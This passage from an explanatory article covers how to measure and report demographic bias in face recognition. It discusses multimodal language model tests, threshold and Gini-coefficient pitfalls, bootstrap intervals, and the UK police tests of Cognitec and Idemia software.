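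Asian and white women, by contrast, had higher FNMRs than men of the same group with all five networks. In the table, their rate is about three times the men's, whichever training set the network used. Pose, brightness and general quality are unlikely to explain this, since Wu and Bowyer selected images on those criteria, but makeup and hairstyle could.

### Multimodal language models

A more drastic change of algorithm is to use a multimodal language model, which takes pictures as well as text and usually hasn't been trained specifically to match faces. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) tested nine open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two pictures were to show the same person, and used the rating as the similarity score. They dropped one model because it gave only two different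 ratings.

The groups with the most errors sometimes differed from those reported for dedicated face recognition systems. On a sample from IJB-C, five of the eight models had their highest equal error rate for Caucasian people. On RFW, all eight had their highest rate for African people, which is closer to the usual pattern, but seven had their lowest for Asian people. FaceLLM-8B, the most accurate model and the only one tuned for faces, had error rates on RFW of 35% for African, 28% for Caucasian and 21% for Asian people.

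These results are not enough evidence to conclude that language models have a different bias. Öztürk and colleagues did not run a dedicated face recognition system on the same pairs, so the unusual pattern on IJB-C could come from the pictures. The equal error rate also uses a separate threshold for each group, whereas NIST's high rates for East Asian faces are false match rates at one shared threshold. And the IJB-C sample had only about 670 comparisons between African people, too few for a difference of one percentage point to mean much.

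The comparison between the two datasets is more informative because the images changed while each model stayed the same. FaceLLM-8B and four other models did worst on Caucasian people in one dataset and on African people in the other, so a fixed bias toward one group can't fully explain the results.

These models also show why a vanishing gap between demographic groups isn't necessarily a success. Ovis1.5 had the most equal false match rates on RFW, but its error rate was 49%, about the same as guessing.

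### When image and algorithm interact

Combining the two designs can show how much of a gap comes from the images and how much from the algorithm, say 60% and 40%, only if the two effects are additive. They aren't when an algorithm loses more accuracy in poor light for one group than for another.

In the earlier lighting example, group B had more dim pairs than group A, and the algorithm also failed on a larger share of them (8% against 5%). Suppose a new algorithm does no better in good light but fails on only 1.5% of dim pairs in either group.

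| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current algorithm, current lighting | 1.4% | 4.5% | 3.1 points |
| Current algorithm, B's lighting improved to match A's | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.3 points |
| New algorithm, current lighting | 1.05% | 1.25% | 0.2 points |

Better lighting removes 90% of the gap, and a better algorithm removes slightly more. Both figures are correct even though they total more than 180%, because most of the extra errors occur only when the image is dim and the algorithm handles dim images badly, so fixing either problem prevents them. A result standardised for lighting therefore applies to the algorithm tested and may differ for another algorithm.

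The beard experiment contains a real interaction of this kind. d′ is higher for Caucasian men in clean-shaven pairs and for African-American men in the other pairs. The size of the difference also depends on the training data. In pairs where only one picture has facial hair, the difference between the races is 0.36 with balanced training, compared with 0.67 when training only on faces with facial hair and 0.53 when training only on clean-shaven faces. Even the direction of a gap may not carry over from one algorithm to the next, since two matchers gave conflicting results for African-American and Caucasian men in the brightness study by Wu and colleagues.

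## Checking and reporting the result

After adjustment for a covariate, a gap between groups can shrink for reasons unrelated to that covariate. A reviewer can look for these reasons by checking the analyst's choices in roughly the order they were made, starting with which images remained for comparison.

### Overlap and balance

The reviewer first needs a table showing the number of people and pairs from each group at every covariate value. Overlap has failed if one group has no pairs at some value, or so few people that one person could change the result. In the MORPH brightness study, for example, the false match rate for very dark pictures of Caucasian men came from a single false match.

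Standardisation can hide poor overlap by giving a few pairs a large weight. Suppose a group has 900 pairs in good light and 100 in dim light, and the analyst standardises to an even mix. Each dim pair then counts nine times as much as each well-lit one. The effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is the weight of each pair. The result is 360, so the 1,000 pairs carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. When the effective size is far below the actual size, the estimate depends on a small part of the data.

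After matching, the analyst should compare the groups' covariates again. The usual measure is the standardised difference, which has the same formula as d′ but uses covariate values instead of scores. Many statisticians treat a value above 0.1 as a sign of poor balance. Before matching, the brightness of African-American and Caucasian men's pictures in MORPH differed by about 1.7 on this measure. When Pangelinan and colleagues kept only pictures with several histogram peaks, a difference well over 1 probably remained between the two groups of women.

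Groups can have the same average brightness but different shares of very dark pictures, so the extremes need checking too. Covariates that the analyst did not match on, such as age and the time between two pictures, also need checking, because matching on brightness can make the groups differ more on them.

### Images that never got a score

Quality filters and failed captures can create or hide a gap, so a study should account for every attempt. It can calculate the gap twice, once without the rejected attempts and once counting them as failures. Suppose the FNMR is 1% in both groups among the pairs with scores, but the camera or filter rejected 2% of group A's attempts and 8% of group B's. Counting the rejections as failures gives 3.0% for A and 8.9% for B. If the conclusion changes this much, the scored pairs alone can't support it.

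The same method gives misleading false match rates (FMRs). A missing image can't match a stranger, so counting it as a correct rejection lowers the FMR of the group with more missing images.

### One threshold for everyone

The standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, first published in 2024, covers how to measure and report differences in biometric performance between demographic groups. It recommends applying one threshold to all groups and calculating each group's FMR and FNMR at that threshold, according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026).

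Most academic papers instead report each group's accuracy at the threshold that maximizes it. Linghu and colleagues argue that this makes algorithms look fairer than they would be in use. In the earlier example, where pairs of strangers from group B scored slightly higher than pairs from group A, a shared threshold gave B nine times A's false match rate. At their own best thresholds, 0.40 and 0.43, the groups have accuracies of 99.87% and 99.65%, so the difference looks trivial.

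Reviewers should be suspicious of a paper that gives one accuracy per group and no threshold. They should also be suspicious of one that sets the false match rate to the same value within each group, because this hides any gap in false matches between groups.

Linghu and colleagues follow the standard in summarising the groups' error rates with a Gini coefficient:

G = (D / (D − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| / (2D² · ē)

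D is the number of groups, eᵢ is the error rate of group i, and ē is the average of the groups' rates. The coefficient is 0 if all rates are equal and 1 if all the errors fall in one group.

In a test on web photographs of four ethnic groups, the standard deviation of the groups' accuracies was 0.93 percentage points for a smaller ArcFace network and 0.67 for a larger one, so the larger network was fairer by that measure. But its Gini coefficients were higher for both false matches (0.88 versus 0.64) and false non-matches (0.16 versus 0.13), so it was less fair by those measures.

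The coefficients for false matches are very uncertain. Nearly all the published values for this dataset fall at intervals of about 0.06, as they would if 11 false matches were divided among four groups. A split of 7, 2, 2 and 0 gives 0.64, and a split of 9, 2, 0 and 0 gives 0.88, so moving two false matches to a different group would be enough to raise the coefficient from 0.64 to 0.88. The larger network also had a higher coefficient on two other test sets, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

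### Too few errors to show a gap

At an FNMR of 0.2%, 1,000 mated pairs would produce two errors on average. If a test of 1,000 independent pairs finds no errors, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, because a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making no errors, (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰. In general, when n independent trials produce no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

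Matching can therefore make a gap disappear just by discarding data. Suppose the FNMR is 0.2% in group A and 0.4% in group B. With 50,000 pairs each, the expected errors are 100 and 200, and the gap is obvious. If matching leaves 1,000 pairs each and doesn't change either rate, the expected errors are 2 and 4. Group B will then have no more errors than group A about 27% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study needs about 11,700 independent pairs per group.

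A confidence interval that still includes the original gap after matching is a warning sign. The analyst can also draw many random, unmatched subsets of the same size as the matched set, as Bhatta and colleagues did for hairstyle. If a large share of these also show no gap, the matched result is not evidence that the covariate explained the original gap.

### Resampling people

Because several pairs from one person are not independent, confidence intervals should reflect the number of people. The bootstrap does this by imitating the recruitment of a new sample:

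1. From each group of n people, draw n at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include all of a person's mated pairs as many times as the person was drawn. For a non-mated pair, multiply the numbers of times the two people were drawn. Never treat two copies of one person as strangers.
3. Set the threshold and any standardisation weights again, and recalculate the gap.
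4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the interval.

Suppose 100 people have 10 mated pairs each, and all 20 errors come from two people, so the FNMR is 2%. Treating the pairs as independent gives an interval of about 1.1% to 2.9%, while resampling people gives about 0% to 5%.

The bootstrap fails when there are no errors, because every resample also has none, so the interval has zero width. The 3/n rule, with n as the number of people, is a cautious alternative.

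Shuffling the group labels among the people also shows how large a gap chance alone can produce. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, did something close to this by grouping people by the first letter of their names. The share of non-mated pairs wrongly accepted still ranged from 5% to 10% across the four groups. Initials should hardly affect recognition, so the result is evidence that a twofold gap can come from which people happen to be in each group. It supports this better than it supports Alsayed's own conclusion that fairness measures conflict.

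### A factor nobody measured

An analyst can calculate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain the remaining gap. If the factor multiplies the error rate by k, and is present in a share p_A of group A's pairs and p_B of group B's, it produces by itself a ratio between the groups of

R = [1 + p_B · (k − 1)] / [1 + p_A · (k − 1)]

Suppose women's FNMR is still twice men's after adjustment, and nobody recorded makeup. Makeup might differ between the two pictures in 40% of women's mated pairs and 2% of men's. If a change of makeup doubles the error rate (k = 2), R is 1.37, and women's rate would still be 1.46 times men's without that effect. A change of makeup would have to multiply the error rate by 3.8 to explain the whole gap. The conclusion is fragile if a plausible value of k is enough to remove the gap.

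R can never exceed k, so very large gaps are harder to attribute to an unmeasured factor. A single such factor would have to multiply false matches at least 34-fold to account for ArcFace's gap between African-American women and Caucasian men at equal exposure, though several factors together could each be weaker.

### Repeating the result

If a gap reverses with another algorithm or another dataset, the original finding applies only to the combination tested.

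Thresholds carry over even less well than gaps. Essex Police said it would set its live system to "0.6 or above" to equalise false positives between groups. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, campaigners pointed out that this figure came from a test of NEC's algorithm, while Essex used Corsight's. A score of 0.6 means something different on each algorithm.

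### The UK police database test

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a match to an unknown person. They run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). On 4 December 2025, the Home Office published a test of the software police used for these searches, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test.

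The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers from the image collection made for Mansfield's study. Some were custody-style portraits with even lighting and a grey background. The others were smartphone pictures, ordinary camera pictures and selfies, taken indoors and outdoors in the available light. They used these pictures to search a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs. The gallery had about 30,000 images for each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

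In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer was not in the gallery. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of these searches that returned at least one candidate above the threshold.

| Group | People | FPIR at 0.70 | FPIR at 0.75 | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Black men | 51 | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
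| Asian women | 53 | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 45 | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| White women | 82 | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| White men | 86 | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gini coefficient | – | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The last row applies the Gini formula to the published rates. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the gap between Black and white women from 57 percentage points to 10, but increases the ratio from about 5 to about 100 and also increases the Gini coefficient. The higher threshold reduces false positives for every group, but whether it is fairer depends on the measure. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software found only 91.9% of the people who were in the gallery.

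The threshold that police used matters a great deal, but *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the authorities would not disclose it. The Home Office said that at the operational setting the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches. In the test, that share was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85, so the setting was probably no higher than about 0.80. The table shows large gaps at 0.80 and every lower threshold listed, which is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's description of the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

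Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the decision a month later, after the share of searches producing potential matches had fallen from 56% to 14% and forces had complained. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only just before publication, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

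The test passes several of the checks. It used the same threshold for every group, the gallery held the same number of images of each group's own sex and ethnicity, and everyone was photographed with the same types of camera. The volunteers' pictures were in focus and had similar resolution. In the searches for people who were in the gallery, the software processed all but one picture. That count somewhat understates its failures, because the testers could mark the eyes by hand when a result looked anomalous, and they did so for 28 pictures.

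The published standard errors also seem to reflect the number of people. For Black women, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, about twice what it would be if the searches were independent, so the 95% interval is roughly 5% to 15%. The hundredfold ratio is much less certain than the existence of a gap. The FPIR for all white volunteers was 0.04% with a standard error of 0.04%, as would happen if the false positives all came from one person.

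The test is weaker at balancing the groups it compares. The testers report results by age and by ethnicity, but not by ethnicity within age bands. At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41, so a difference in age between Black and white volunteers could account for part of the gap in FPIR between them. The gallery was also balanced by number of images rather than number of people. If the police needed more repeat photographs to reach 30,000 images of Black women, the Black women who volunteered had fewer potential lookalikes in the gallery, and the test understates the gap.

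Nobody controlled makeup or hairstyle, and the volunteers could wear sunglasses and hats in most pictures. The analysis also has no measure of skin tone. It therefore can't show how much of the 9.9% comes from Black women's faces, their hair or makeup, the lighting, or the data Cognitec used to train the software. Dark skin alone probably doesn't explain it, since Black men had a rate of only 0.4%.

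The test's rates also don't apply to the real database. If its 19 million images had the same demographic mix as the arrests that the National Physical Laboratory cites, about 190,000 would show Black women and 2.5 million would show white women. By a rough calculation, the FPIR at 0.80 would then be near 50% for Black women and 8% for white women. Both rates would be far higher than in the test, but the ratio between them would be about 6 instead of 100.

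### The replacement algorithm

The laboratory ran the same searches with an algorithm from Idemia, which the Home Office had chosen as a replacement. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports no errors of either kind at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981. This result also helps confirm Cognitec's false positives, because if a volunteer's own custody photograph had been in the gallery by mistake, Idemia's algorithm would probably have given it a score in the range for mated pairs.

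At a looser threshold that gave an overall FPIR of 2%, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. Both algorithms processed the same photographs, so most of the hundredfold ratio must depend on the Cognitec software. That version dates from 2020, and the company says later versions have much less bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

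The group that was hardest to find also differed between algorithms. At strict thresholds, Cognitec's software found 83.0% of Black men and 90.1% of Black women, while Idemia's found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes a new algorithm for these searches as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". If this is Idemia's algorithm, the published test does not support so strong a claim. Zero false positives among 60 Black women is compatible with up to about 5% of Black women having one. The testers identified the error-free thresholds using the same volunteers, so they still need to confirm those thresholds on new people. The real database is also about 100 times the size of the test gallery.

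The laboratory's definition of fairness adds to the problem, because a system qualifies as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A system is therefore more likely to pass if the test is smaller. At an overall FPIR of 5%, Idemia's rates were 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, yet the differences among the six groups were not significant (p = 0.068).

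Police pictures are often worse than the volunteers' pictures. In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that some users had searched with blurred images and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. It also found that some investigators did not know they needed further evidence before acting on a match, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. The Home Office plans to require independent bias testing of police systems and says forces can start using the new algorithm in 2027.

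### What a study should publish

- The effect it estimates, and whether it treats each covariate as a confounder or a mediator.
- The number of people, images and pairs in each group before and after every selection step, including failed captures and rejected images.
- The algorithm's version, the shared threshold, and the size and demographic mix of any gallery.
- The number of false matches and false non-matches in each group, alongside the rates and any summary measure.
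- How it measured each covariate, how often the labels were wrong, and how the groups compared before and after adjustment.
- Intervals from resampling people, for the original gap, the adjusted gap and the change between them.
- The strength an unmeasured factor would need to overturn the result, and the outcome with at least one other algorithm and dataset.
- The individual scores with anonymous person codes, if the participants' consent allows it.
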